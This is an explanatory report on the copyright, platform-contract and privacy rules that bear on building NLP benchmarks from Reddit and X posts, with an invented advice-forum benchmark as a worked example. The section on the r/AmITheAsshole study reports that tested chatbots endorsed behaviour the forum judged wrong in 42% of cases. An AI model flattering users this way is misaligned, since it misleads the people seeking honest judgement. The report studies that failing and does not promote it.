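# Building NLP benchmarks from public social media posts: copyright, licences, redistribution and privacy

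## How a benchmark is made from public posts, and whose rights are involved

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to classify, interpret and produce human language. Researchers compare these systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, usually with correct labels. Many benchmarks consist of posts that people wrote on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit and similar sites for other purposes. SocialMediaIE's *MetaCorpus*, a public list of social media datasets, has well over a hundred entries for Twitter alone, on subjects from sarcasm and hate speech to rumours and disaster reports. A researcher who copies, labels and publishes a post is using another person's writing, often about that person's private life, taken from a company's website. Copyright, contract, privacy law and the research community's own standards all apply to this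 work, and their requirements sometimes conflict.

### What makes a dataset a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent some task or ability and that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The metric reduces a system's performance to a single number. The dataset always includes test items and sometimes training items. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adds to this definition that the test items must be separate from the training data.

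*TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) is a typical benchmark made from public posts. It combines seven existing tasks, including detecting irony, offensive language and an author's stance on a topic, and specifies which posts are for training and which are for testing. In the irony task, a system marks each of 784 test posts as ironic or not. The whole benchmark has about 200,000 posts. A successor, *SuperTweetEval* (Antypas, Ushio and colleagues, 2023), has twelve datasets and 255,170 posts.

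A training corpus is the text a system learns from. It is usually much larger than a benchmark, it often needs no labels, and its owner can keep it private and publish only the finished model. Barbieri and colleagues adapted a language model to the way people write on Twitter by training it on 60 million tweets, about 300 times the size of their benchmark.

A dataset for a single study is built to answer one team's question. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026), for instance, combines archives of Reddit posts up to April 2026 with snapshots of forum rules and moderators that the researchers took about monthly between 2020 and 2023. Other scholars may want that data to check the findings, but the study can succeed even if nobody else ever runs a system on the data.

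A benchmark has to give every team the same posts, because if two teams test their systems on different posts, nobody can tell whether the better score reflects a better system or easier posts. Raji and colleagues trace this practice to the 1980s, when speech recognition and machine translation researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, began to work from common public data and submit their methods to a scoring referee. Because the task stayed the same, they could see steady small gains. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) formally requires a stable, shared dataset. By default nobody may add to the dataset or tidy it after publication, and outsiders must be able to find it, obtain it and tell one version from another. Redistribution, which means giving copies to people with no link to the original project, is therefore central to a benchmark's purpose, but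 it is also what the people who wrote the posts have most reason to object to.

### The parties and the four kinds of rule

Five parties have an interest in the benchmark. The author wrote the post. The people mentioned in it, such as a former partner or an employer, may not know it exists. The platform runs the site where it was posted. The dataset builder collects, labels and releases the posts, and the later user downloads the benchmark to test a system.

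Copyright in a post normally belongs to its author. Anyone who copies or publishes the text needs permission, unless the post isn't original enough to be protected or the law makes an exception, as it does for research in several countries. In the European Union, a platform may also hold a right in its database as a whole.

A platform's terms impose contractual obligations on its users and on those who take its data. The platform can respond to a breach by suspending accounts, cutting off access or suing.

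Privacy law protects the people whom a text identifies or could identify, whether or not they wrote it. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a compliance guide for research on social media data, stresses how broadly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting posts, storing usernames, cleaning the text and publishing it, even when the posts are public.

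Research norms come from ethics boards, conferences and peer reviewers. Breaking one may be legal, but a conference can still reject the paper.

A research project can satisfy one kind of rule and still break another. New York University's Ad Observer project collected advertising data from users who had given informed consent, which is about as strong a position on privacy as a researcher can have. Oh and colleagues recount that Meta still shut down the researchers' accounts for violating its terms.

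### From source to published test

The work runs through seven steps, and the balance of interests shifts along the way.

| Step | Who has most at stake | Rules that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a source | Author, platform | Research norms, contract |
| Collect | Author, platform | Copyright, contract, privacy law |
| Filter | Author, people mentioned, later user | Privacy law, copyright, research norms |
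| Label | Author, people mentioned, dataset builder | Copyright, privacy law, research norms |
| Document | Dataset builder, later user | Research norms, privacy law |
| Release | All five | All four |
| Maintain | Author, people mentioned, later user | Privacy law, contract, research norms |

Much of how a benchmark is made depends on where its posts come from. One option is to ask people to donate their posts. In *The Community Archive*, Duderstadt, Vendrov and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,374,594 posts from 244 X accounts whose owners downloaded their own archives and donated them. The donors had agreed, but the people they mentioned had not, so the team replaced account names with anonymous tokens. Relying on donations narrows the sample. A fifth of the accounts wrote 64% of the posts, and the team does not present the archive as typical of X. Asking is also rare. The team compared its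 archive with nine other X datasets, including TweetEval, and found that none had the consent of the people who wrote the posts.

Many researchers have instead used an existing archive. For Reddit, that was long Pushshift, which began collecting data in 2015. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) reports 651,778,198 submissions (the posts that open a discussion) and 5,601,331,385 comments from June 2005 to April 2019. More than 100 peer-reviewed publications had used Pushshift data by late 2019. The archive is not itself a benchmark because it has no task, labels or metric.

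A dataset builder can collect posts directly through an API or by scraping. An API (application programming interface) is a platform's official channel for programs to request data. Scraping means using a program to collect the site's web pages without the API and extract their text. Pushshift's software could do both. Reddit's API supplies posts, comments, votes and user data, though Reddit now grants access case by case, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). API users must expressly accept the developer terms, so it is hard to dispute that they have a contract with the platform. Scraping gives the builder more freedom but, in Oh and colleagues' assessment, carries the highest legal risk.

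Either method makes copies, and the copies contain more than text. Pushshift's record of a Reddit submission includes the account name, time, forum, title and score. It also includes the Post ID, the identifier that the platform assigns to a post (on Reddit, a short string of letters and digits). Anyone with the Post ID can look up the post while it is online.

Builders then filter the collected posts down to usable items, often discarding most of them. For a task in which systems guess the missing emoji, Antypas and colleagues gathered 7,379,453 tweets, kept those with a single emoji at the end, removed near-duplicates and finished with 105,000. These choices matter to later users because they determine what sort of language the benchmark represents. Builders also remove details from the posts, which affects the privacy of the people in them. Antypas and colleagues replaced web links with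 a placeholder and masked the handles of unverified accounts. This protects people less than it seems to, since one sample item in their paper hides a handle but leaves what appears to be the account holder's full name beside it. Under EU law, according to Oh and colleagues, each cleaned version also counts as a new copy for copyright purposes.

Dataset builders turn posts into test questions by adding labels. To build a set of 1,000 tweet pairs, Antypas and colleagues paid three native English speakers to rate how similar the tweets in each pair were. The builder creates such labels and can normally decide who may use them, but the text of each post remains its author's. Other builders use judgments that forum users have already made. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025)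 treated the top comment's verdict as the correct answer, so each test item involves a second author. Commercial AI models now do some of this work as well. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select and sort sentences from the forum r/Advice, which meant sending forum users' words to an outside company.

Documentation records where the posts came from, how the builder changed them and what later users may do with them. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP, asks for these details in a checklist. Permission usually takes the form of a licence, in which a rights holder lets others use a work on stated conditions. Licence information can be patchy. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tweet_eval*, which describes TweetEval on a widely used site for sharing datasets, lists the licence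 for five of the seven subsets as "Undefined". The hate speech subset needs permission from its makers, and the sentiment subset has a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which allows reuse with credit. Users of all seven must also comply with Twitter's terms. Only the sentiment subset therefore comes with clear written permission, and its licence can cover only the rights its issuers held.

Releasing a benchmark involves every party and every kind of rule. Barbieri and colleagues limited the training and validation posts for their emoji task to 50,000 to comply with Twitter's distribution policy. The original competition had shared Post IDs instead of text, and its training set was about ten times as large. Barbieri and colleagues attribute the low scores on the task to their smaller training set.

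Sharing Post IDs also has drawbacks. Each later user must download the posts again from the platform, which researchers call rehydration, and Duderstadt and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden of copyright compliance to that user. Rehydration also works only while the platform allows it. Media Cloud, a service that helps researchers search news and social media, announced in *Update to Tooling* (2023) that it had disabled its X and Reddit searches because public research access to both had closed.

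Builders who maintain a benchmark can't fully resolve the conflict between keeping it unchanged and respecting authors who delete their posts or change their minds. Contributors to the Community Archive can withdraw their posts at any time. According to *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, a blog post about Reddit's decision to cut off Pushshift's access, the archive had trouble keeping up with deletion requests, and some people used it to find messages that others had deleted. Only forum moderators approved by Reddit can now use Pushshift.

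The old copies still circulate. Oh and colleagues describe vast Reddit archives that people share through torrents, which transfer files directly between users' computers. A separate project, Arctic Shift, continues to release new Reddit data every month. A benchmark's builder can number each version, drop deleted posts from the next one and ask users to name the version they tested on. But scores from different versions are then harder to compare, and the deleted posts remain in every earlier download.

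### An invented case

These interests conflict sharply on advice forums, because the posts are both useful to researchers and personal. Cheng and colleagues took 4,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts from existing collections, fetched the top comments through Reddit's API, and released their data on GitHub. Half of the posts described behaviour that the forum had judged wrong, and the eight models they tested approved of it in 42% of those cases on average, a tendency that factual questions would not have revealed.

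Suppose a university team wants to build a similar test. It takes 5,000 posts from a Reddit personal-advice forum that anyone can read without an account. Many posts describe a partner, relative or colleague. Some mention a town, job or illness, and some contain insults or slurs. The team has not contacted the people who wrote the posts or anyone mentioned in them. Its members label each post with the advice they think is best. They want to publish the posts and labels together as a test of chatbots' judgement, for other universities and chatbot companies to use.

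## When copyright allows posts to be copied for research

Copyright arises as soon as someone writes an original text, without registration or a copyright notice. In the EU, the UK, the US and Japan, it normally lasts until 70 years after the writer's death. Posting a text publicly does not end copyright. A dataset builder therefore needs to know whether copyright protects a given post and, if so, whether the law allows the planned use without permission.

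### Which posts copyright protects

In the EU, copyright protects a text only if it is its author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered how short such a text can be in *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009). Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspapers and searched them for words that interested its clients. For each match, its software kept the search word and the five words on either side, eleven in all. An association of newspaper publishers argued that Infopaq needed permission.

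The court reasoned that nobody owns single words, but a writer can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them. Copying an eleven-word extract could therefore infringe copyright if the extract expressed the journalist's own creation. The court left the Danish judges to decide whether these extracts did. It added that many short extracts could together reproduce long passages of an article.

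The court did not set eleven words, or any other length, as a minimum. Solicitors Journal's *Read between the lines* points out that Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" line has ten words, while a random eleven-word slice of a law report can be meaningless. In later cases, according to *Today's the 10-year anniversary of the CJEU judgment that changed EU copyright* (2019), the court looked for "free and creative choices" and the author's "personal touch", and held that labour and skill alone are not enough.

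Consider three posts:

- **"Same here".** Copyright does not protect this. Anyone who agreed with the previous speaker might use the same two words.
- **A one-line joke.** Copyright may protect the wording if the writer made real choices in it. The idea behind the joke is free for anyone to use. If the joke is an old one, the person who posted it did not create it and has no copyright in it.
- **A 600-word story about a quarrel with a sister.** Copyright almost certainly protects this, however clumsy the writing. The facts of the quarrel are free to use, but the way the writer tells them is not.

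Nearly every post in the invented advice benchmark is of the last kind. A benchmark of short tweets would be more mixed, but sorting thousands of them by originality would be slow and unreliable, so a builder is better off assuming that copyright protects any post longer than a stock phrase.

US copyright law also requires very little creativity. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* concerned headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at the legal database Westlaw add to court opinions, which anyone may copy without the headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court held the headnotes copyrightable. The group thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The ruling makes it harder to argue that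 a post is free to copy merely because it is short and factual.

### Who owns a post

The writer of a post owns the copyright, unless the post was part of the writer's job and the employer owns it. Reddit's and X's user agreements leave ownership with the user but give the company a worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive licence to copy, adapt and distribute the post, and to pass those permissions on to others (sublicensing). The company can therefore show the post in its app, let a news site embed it or sell an AI developer access to it.

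A researcher gets permission under this licence only if the platform grants it, usually through its developer terms and within the limits they set. The platform cannot grant rights that the user never had. If someone pastes a newspaper article into a Reddit post, Reddit does not acquire the newspaper's rights. Benchmarks that pair a post with a comment, as Cheng and colleagues' does, have at least two copyright owners for each item.

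### Which steps involve copyright

The EU's main copyright directive, from 2001, defines copying broadly. It covers direct and indirect copies, whether temporary or permanent, in any form and of all or part of a work. A research team makes copies when it downloads 5,000 posts, saves them on a university server, cleans them, or sends them to annotators or a commercial AI model. Adding a label to a post the team already holds does not make a copy.

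US law also gives copyright owners control over adaptations of their work, including translations, and European countries have similar rules. A team that translated English posts into Danish to make a Danish test would need to consider these rules.

Uploading the benchmark to a public site such as GitHub makes the posts available to the public, which is a separate act from copying them. A post's author can object to this even if the law excused every earlier copy, and it is no defence that the material was already online. Albrecht (2026), in *LG Hamburg*, describes a judgment of 17 September 2026 in which the Hamburg Regional Court upheld all of a photographer's claims over pictures on Pinterest. The court held that pinning or "re-pinning" a picture without permission can infringe the right of making available, even though a re-pin only repeats what another user has already posted.

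EU law allows some temporary copies, such as those a browser makes while loading a page. This exception does not cover a benchmark, because the dataset builder keeps the posts on purpose. The CJEU explained in Infopaq that the copy must be transient, and that software must delete it automatically once the technical process is over. Infopaq's printed extracts did not qualify because they would last until someone chose to throw them away.

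### The exceptions for text and data mining

The most important copyright exceptions for researchers in the EU are Articles 3 and 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019). Member states had to write both into their own laws. The two articles cover text and data mining (TDM), which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

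Article 3 applies to research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums. A research organisation is a university, research institute or similar body whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research or have a state-recognised public-interest mission. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. A university can still work with a company and use that company's tools.

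These organisations may copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and contract terms that contradict the exception are unenforceable. The organisations must store the copies with appropriate security and may keep them for research, including to verify results. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* stresses the importance of keeping copies for verification, because other scientists can check empirical work only if the data still exist.

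Article 4 is open to anyone, including a chatbot company. It also requires lawful access, but it is weaker in three ways. It does not apply if the copyright owner has expressly and "in an appropriate manner" reserved the right to mine the work, such as by machine-readable means for material online. The user may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. The rule against contrary contract terms does not cover Article 4.

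Lawful access includes material that anyone can read online without paying. It probably does not include material that a researcher reached by circumventing a technical barrier. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that, in a 2026 case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court found that the AI music company Suno had no lawful access to songs because it had circumvented YouTube's download restrictions. White and Bogataj Jančič, in *Articles 3-4*, write that technical protection measures cannot take away researchers' rights under Article 3. Researchers still do not have permission to circumvent those measures, because the directive keeps their legal protection. The directive instead expects copyright owners to give researchers access, and governments to step in if the owners refuse. Copying posts that anyone can read without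 an account, like those in the invented case, is much easier to defend than copying posts from a private group.

Some benchmark work is not clearly text and data mining. Collecting posts by program, removing duplicates and searching for slurs easily fit the definition. Paying people to read 5,000 posts and write down the best advice fits less well, because the analysis is not automated. The team could argue that this labelling is one stage of an automated project whose purpose is to run chatbots on the posts and measure their answers, but the courts have not settled the question.

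**Neither article covers making works available to the public.** Both excuse only "reproductions and extractions", where extraction means taking material out of a protected database. A university in the EU can therefore download and analyse the 5,000 posts under Article 3, but it needs another legal basis to put their text on GitHub.

National law sometimes allows limited sharing. Section 60d of the German Copyright Act lets non-commercial research bodies share the copies they make for text and data mining with a defined group of people for joint research, and with individual outsiders checking the quality of the research. Access must end once the joint research or quality check is finished. This would help with a project between two universities or with peer review, but not with a benchmark that anyone can download indefinitely.

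Under section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The copy must acknowledge the source where practical. As in Article 3, a contract cannot remove this right. But section 29A is stricter than the EU rules about sharing, because transferring the copy to anyone else, or using it for any other purpose, is an infringement unless the copyright owner agrees. A UK team can therefore use section 29A to build the advice benchmark for its own experiments, but not to send the text to a colleague elsewhere.

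Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act is the most generous of these provisions. It lets anyone, including a company, use a work in any way and to the extent necessary when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example. Because it allows use "in any way", it can also cover passing copies on. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency also considers that the exception does not apply if enjoyment is even one of several purposes. It is therefore less certain that the exception covers a file of 5,000 stories about family quarrels that anyone can download and read than a file that only a scoring program opens.

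| Rule | Who can use it | Can the owner opt out? | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | No | Copying to mine for research; secure storage, including to verify results |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Yes | Copying to mine for any purpose; storage while the mining requires it |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone doing non-commercial research | No | Copying for analysis, without transfer to others |
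| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | No formal opt-out | Any necessary use not aimed at enjoyment, unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
| US, fair use | Anyone | No formal opt-out | Depends on four factors |

### Kneschke v. LAION

The most relevant European case concerns photographs. LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that developers can use to train image generators. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while making the dataset.

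CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, describes how LAION built a new dataset from an existing American dataset of image addresses and descriptions. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded the images from those addresses, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and discarded the pairs that did not match well enough. For the rest, it put the web address, the description and other metadata into the new dataset. The published dataset does not contain the images.

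LAION had downloaded a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock photo agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It applied section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which puts Article 3 of the directive into German law. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the court held that creating a dataset can itself count as scientific research. The court found it enough that LAION offered the dataset to scientists free of charge, even though companies could use it too and LAION was not pursuing its own research with it. The court left open whether section 44b, the German version of Article 4, also protected LAION, but remarked that an opt-out in ordinary language is generally sufficient.

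Kneschke appealed, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against him on 10 December 2025. It agreed that downloading the photograph made a copy and that the research exception allowed it. It also held that section 44b applied, which the lower court had left open, because using software to check whether an image matches its description is an automated analysis that yields information. Because that comparison was enough, the court did not need to decide whether training a generative model also qualifies.

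The appeal court disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out. German law requires a reservation for online works to be machine-readable, which the judges took to mean that a machine can interpret it, not merely detect it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the agency's terms did not mention text and data mining by name. A program would have had to infer from the wording that the ban covered mining, and the court did not accept that programs could do this in 2021.

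Kneschke then took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. An AFP report, Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, describes the hearing. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said the question was whether the law justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. Koch also said the court must refer open questions about the directive to the CJEU, which could delay a final answer for a long time.

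The Federal Court has not yet ruled. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for its decision.

The Hamburg rulings are encouraging for work on the advice benchmark up to its release. Under them, building a dataset counts as research even when companies later use the result, and automated filtering counts as text and data mining. A university team also has a stronger claim to be a research organisation than LAION did. The Federal Court could still narrow any of this.

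The rulings offer little guidance on publishing full text, because LAION published web addresses and descriptions, and Kneschke sued only over the download. If LAION had put his photograph in the dataset, it would have needed a defence for making it available to the public, which the mining exceptions do not provide. The closest equivalent for Reddit would be a file of Post IDs and labels, which leaves the text on the platform. A team that publishes 5,000 complete posts goes further than LAION did and cannot rely on these rulings to justify doing so.

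### Machine-readable opt-outs

The opt-out affects builders who rely on Article 4, such as a chatbot company or an independent programmer, but not a university that relies on Article 3.

The best-known machine-readable signal is robots.txt, a text file that a website's operator places at a standard address. It lists which programs may visit which parts of the site, and compliant crawlers read it before they collect anything. The format was designed to manage crawlers, long before the directive existed. Because it controls access by named programs, it is an imprecise way to reserve rights in particular works or to allow search engines while refusing data mining.

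The directive does not settle what else counts as machine-readable. Recital 18, part of its explanatory introduction, includes "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service" among the machine-readable means. This supports the Hamburg Regional Court's view that plain language can be enough. The Higher Regional Court put more weight on the German legislature's aim of letting mining run automatically, without a person reading each site's terms.

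The later ruling may offer little protection to a team that collects posts today, because the judges considered what machines could understand in 2021. Current language models can read a website's terms and report whether they prohibit scraping or data mining, so the wording that failed as an opt-out in 2021 might be valid now. A builder who relies on Article 4 should treat a clear written ban as a valid opt-out and save dated copies of the site's terms and robots.txt file, which would be the best evidence if a dispute began years later.

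It is unclear whether a platform can opt out of data mining for its users, because Article 4 gives that choice to the rightholder. The rightholder of a Reddit post is usually its author, who cannot edit Reddit's robots.txt file and may have no view on data mining. Reddit holds only a non-exclusive licence, but in 2024 it changed the file to keep out crawlers that had no agreement with it. One could argue that a platform's opt-out does not count as its users' own, or that users expect the platform to manage access for them. The Hamburg appeal court did not have to resolve a similar question about the photo agency, because it found the agency's wording insufficient. Until a court decides, it is risky to build a public dataset by ignoring a platform's opt-out on the theory that only users can object.

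### Like Company v. Google

The CJEU has not yet decided *Like Company v. Google*, its first case on generative AI. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion does not bind the court, which has begun its deliberations.

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google used its news articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini for a summary, and the answer included the dimensions of a pool that the article did not mention.

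According to the CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. For completeness, he added that the TDM exception generally allows people to use protected works to train a language model. In the introduction to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional.

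If the judges agree with Szpunar about training, it would be hard to argue that the exception is too narrow to cover testing a model. Publishing the posts in a benchmark would remain the larger obstacle. Szpunar treated the chatbot's answers separately from training. In his view, an answer can infringe a publisher's rights if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, but anyone may repeat the facts. A benchmark that publishes complete posts reproduces all of their wording.

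The case concerns a special right that EU law gives to press publishers, and Like Company does not claim copyright in its articles, so the reasoning may not fully apply to people who write on Reddit. Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them. This is still relevant because dataset builders sometimes make a similar argument about public posts.

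### Fair use in the United States

The United States has no specific exception for text and data mining. It relies on fair use, a general defence that can excuse any act copyright covers, including publication. This makes it more flexible than the European exceptions and much less predictable. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education;
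2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors together. Under the first factor, they also ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character and does not simply replace the original.

Two federal judges in California applied these factors to AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use, and called it exceedingly transformative. He also allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought, but he refused to excuse the pirated copies it had downloaded to build a permanent library. Alsup examined each kind of copy separately, so the purpose of training did not justify every copy the company had made along the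 way. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, though with more reservations. He found that Meta's training was highly transformative and that the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to their market. But he thought such copying would be illegal in many other cases, because a model could flood the market with competing works. The ruling did not cover a separate claim that Meta had distributed the books to others while downloading them through torrents.

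ROSS Intelligence, which wanted to build an AI search tool for lawyers, lost a copyright case to Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence, and ROSS obtained material derived from Westlaw through another company, LegalEase. The ABA Journal reported in February 2025 that Judge Stephanos Bibas had found direct infringement of 2,243 headnotes and rejected the fair use defence. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

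A central issue in the dispute was that ROSS was building a rival product. Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training* reports that the judges at the hearing asked what ROSS had copied, why, and whether its product served a different purpose or competed with the original. They later called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) notes that the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so its ruling does not settle the disputes over chatbots.

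The defendants in these decisions were companies that copied works to train their own products, so none of the decisions concerned a non-commercial test set. The rulings in their favour did not approve releasing the works themselves. The advice benchmark's non-commercial purpose is easier to defend than the companies' purpose, but releasing the posts carries more legal risk than copying them only for training.

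The **purpose** of the use probably favours the team. People posted their stories to get advice, and the team uses them to measure how chatbots give it. The team is also at a university and charges nothing. But chatbot companies would use the benchmark to improve products they sell, which weakens the argument that the use is non-commercial. A court could also treat copying the posts differently from releasing them, as Alsup did with different kinds of copy in his ruling.

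The nature of the work is unlikely to decide the case. The posts are already public, which helps the team. It also helps that most describe real events, because courts protect factual writing less strongly than fiction. But many posts are expressive personal stories.

**Amount.** The team copies every selected post in full, which counts against it. It can argue that a chatbot needs the whole post to judge a quarrel. US courts have accepted complete copying when a new purpose required it. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), an appeals court let Google scan whole books for a search tool, partly because readers saw only short snippets. Anyone who downloads the benchmark can read the full posts, so the team would have to explain why it needs to publish the full text as well as use it.

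**Market effect.** The team's best argument is probably that hardly anyone sells advice posts, and nobody is likely to read a benchmark file instead of visiting Reddit. The main counterargument is that platforms now sell access to posts as AI data, so a free copy might replace a paid one. Judges disagree about whether such harm counts. Bibas counted possible harm to a market for AI training data against ROSS, but Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees for training. Even if a court did count them, much of the lost income would be the platform's, while the copyright belongs to the users.

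The team therefore has a reasonable fair use argument for collecting and analysing the posts, and a less certain one for publishing them. It could strengthen its position by releasing only the text the test needs, removing posts when their writers object, and leaving out posts that their writers might sell, such as serial fiction.

An individual Reddit user is unlikely to sue for copyright infringement. For works of US origin, the owner must register the copyright before suing, and few people register their Reddit posts. An owner who registers too late cannot recover legal fees or statutory damages, which are sums set by law that do not require proof of loss. This lowers the team's financial risk, but it does not make the copying lawful.

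An American team may also be sued in other countries, since people there can download its benchmark. In GEMA's case against Suno, the Munich court accepted jurisdiction over copying done in the United States and applied US law to it. According to The Freelance, the court spent 30 pages explaining fair use to German readers and found that no exception protected Suno.

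## Whether platform terms bind researchers

Users own the copyright in nearly all of a forum's posts, but they seldom sue. Platforms do sue, relying mostly on other law, especially contract law, because they own few of the posts.

A contract binds only those who accept it, whereas copyright applies to everyone, including someone who receives a file of posts from a stranger. Fair use can excuse copying that would otherwise infringe copyright, but it is not a defence to breach of contract. A researcher who agrees not to scrape X and then does so has breached the agreement, even if copyright law would have allowed the copying.

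In the United States, platform terms probably bind a researcher who registered for an API. They are much harder to enforce against someone who read public pages without an account. In the EU, a platform cannot enforce terms that stop a university from mining posts it can lawfully access, but the platform can still restrict publication of the text.

### What X and Reddit require

X (2025) controls its API through a Developer Agreement and a Developer Policy, both last updated on 17 October 2025. Applicants must describe in writing what they plan to do with the data. The description is binding, and any new purpose needs new approval. X may audit their records and may end the agreement for any reason, after which they must delete all X data they hold.

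X does not allow researchers to avoid these conditions by scraping. TechRadar's *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping* (2023) reports that new user terms, effective 29 September 2023, banned crawling or scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent. The earlier terms had allowed crawlers that followed robots.txt. In its current developer guidelines, X threatens scrapers with a permanent ban.

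X also restricts what approved users do with posts. They may not use its API or content to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model" other than Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company. This ban dates from 4 June 2025, according to *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train large* (Vidonne, 2025). X also forbids developers to infer, or store inferences about, a user's health, political beliefs, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, trade union membership, financial difficulties or criminal history.

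Without X's written permission, developers may not publish research that uses its content to measure or identify posts that violate its policies. A team building a hate speech benchmark could therefore have approved access to the posts and still need separate permission to publish a paper about abuse in them.

Reddit requires approval before anyone takes data through its API. Its *Responsible Builder Policy* requires written approval to sell, license, share, mine or scrape Reddit data, or to train AI models on it, and this expressly includes non-commercial work. The policy also bans inferring sensitive characteristics, such as health or political affiliation, and trying to identify the people behind accounts.

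University researchers can apply for non-commercial access, and Reddit runs a separate programme called Reddit for Researchers. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes plans for software that lets academics analyse Reddit data while protecting users' privacy. Such a system can suit a study that produces statistics, but it suits a benchmark less well because later users need the posts themselves. In its policy, Reddit also tells researchers to keep copies no longer than their immediate project strictly requires, while a benchmark has to outlast the project that produced it.

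When Reddit changed its robots.txt file in 2024, it promised that "good faith actors", including researchers, would continue to have access for non-commercial use. Its current policy still offers access, but only after approval.

### The argument that the terms bind

To recover money from a researcher for breach of contract in a US court, a platform has to establish four things:

1. The researcher agreed to the terms.
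2. The terms cover what the researcher did.
3. Copyright law does not displace the claim.
4. The breach caused damage for which the law allows compensation.

Each of these can fail, and the result often depends on how the researcher obtained the posts.

### Did the researcher agree?

An API user can hardly deny having accepted the API's terms, but it may be less clear whether their university has accepted them too. X's agreement requires anyone who signs for an organisation to have authority to bind it, which a doctoral student usually lacks. A university's legal office should therefore read the terms before a student accepts them.

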